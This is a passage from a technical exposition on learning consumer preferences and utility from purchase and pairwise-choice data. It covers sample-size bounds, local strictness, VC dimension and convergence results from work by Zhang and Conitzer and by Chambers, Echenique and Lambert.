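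When prices are random instead, the required sample size is between order (n + ln(1/δ))/ε and order (n(k ln n + ln(1/ε)) + ln(1/δ))/ε. The upper bound holds for any list of values that fits the purchases, as a test requires, but it is very loose in ordinary cases. With 50 goods, k = 25, ε = δ = 0.1 and the constant set to 1, it gives about 50,000 purchases. In simulations with uniformly drawn values and prices, 500 purchases brought the error rate below 10 percent for every n and k that Zhang and Conitzer tried, including this one.

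A shopper who knows that the shop is learning their preferences may pretend to want things less to get lower prices later. Zhang and Conitzer point out that a final pricing rule in which each buyer pays the cost their purchase imposes on others removes this incentive.

### Choices between two options

Many experiments offer people two options at a time instead of a budget. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019, published in *Econometrica* in 2021), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert worked out when such choices eventually reveal a person's whole ranking.

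As with budgets, a ranking that treats all options as equally good would fit any data, so Chambers and colleagues require preferences to be locally strict. This means that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y respectively, such that x′ is strictly better than y′.

Local strictness alone isn't enough. Suppose the options are amounts between 0 and 1, the subject always prefers more, and the experiment never offers exactly 0. Another ranking could agree with the subject on all amounts above 1/k, but rank smaller amounts higher the closer they are to 0, with 0 level with 1. This ranking is locally strict, and it fits any finite set of choices if k is large enough. As k grows, these rankings approach one that still puts 0 at the top. To exclude such cases, the analyst must work with a closed class, in which the limit of any sequence of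 rankings is also in the class and locally strict. For bundles of goods, it's enough that everyone strictly prefers more of every good and that preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity.

The experiment must also use options that come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and eventually offer every pair of the options it uses. This takes many observations, since 100 options make 4,950 pairs. Under these conditions, all rankings in the class that fit the data converge to the same ranking, however the analyst picks them.

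By the theorem, if some ranking in the class fits the data at every stage, then a single ranking fits the whole sequence of choices. So if no ranking in the class fits a subject's whole sequence, some finite part of the experiment will reveal this, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

A second model allows mistakes. The pairs are random, and the subject chooses the better option with a probability above one half, which may vary by pair. The analyst picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. Chambers and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the true ranking, even if the analyst doesn't know the mistake probabilities or the distribution of the pairs.

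They also bound the sample size needed when the class has a finite VC dimension. It is of order ln(1/δ)/r², where r is the smallest drop in agreement with the subject's choices when a ranking at distance η replaces the true one. For expected utility over lotteries with three prizes, and mistake probabilities safely below one half, they get a sample of order 1/η¹⁶, so halving the error would take 65,536 times as much data. This is far too pessimistic, because two expected-utility rankings at distance η disagree about a share of random pairs that is at least proportional to η. That makes r at least proportional to η as well, so their own formula gives 1/η², and halving the error takes four times as much data.

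Recovering someone's ranking doesn't automatically recover their utility. In *Recovering utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) give an example in which the analyst knows the ranking exactly but represents it by flatter and flatter utility functions. These approach a constant, which describes someone who is indifferent to everything. For bets on uncertain events with money prizes, they prevent this by fixing the scale, setting the utility of the worst prize to 0 and of the best to 1. If the estimated rankings then converge to the true one, the estimates of the person's attitude to risk and of how they weigh the events also converge to the true ones.

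For bundles, they define utility as the number u such that the consumer is indifferent between the bundle and u units of every good. For example, a consumer who maximises the product of two quantities gives (2, 4) a utility of about 2.83, because 2.83 × 2.83 is about 2 × 4. They assume that either all these utility functions share a Lipschitz constant or tastes are homothetic, and that the chance of a mistake stays a fixed distance below one half. The utility function that explains the most choices then converges to the true one. The linear model in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) violates the assumption about mistakes. It adds random noise to the difference in utility, so the chance of a mistake is close to one half when two options have nearly equal utility.

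The speed of convergence again depends on the VC dimension V. With d goods and n choices, the error shrinks in proportion to (V/n)^(1/(4d)) under homothetic tastes. The theorem states a faster rate, (V/n)^(1/(2d)), for the Lipschitz case, but its proof supports only the slower one. At the slower rate, halving the error with two goods takes 256 times as many choices. Even this rate requires a finite V, and V is infinite for the class of all homothetic tastes because an indifference curve can bend slightly in or out along any number of directions independently. To get a rate, the analyst has to narrow the class further, for example to CES utilities.
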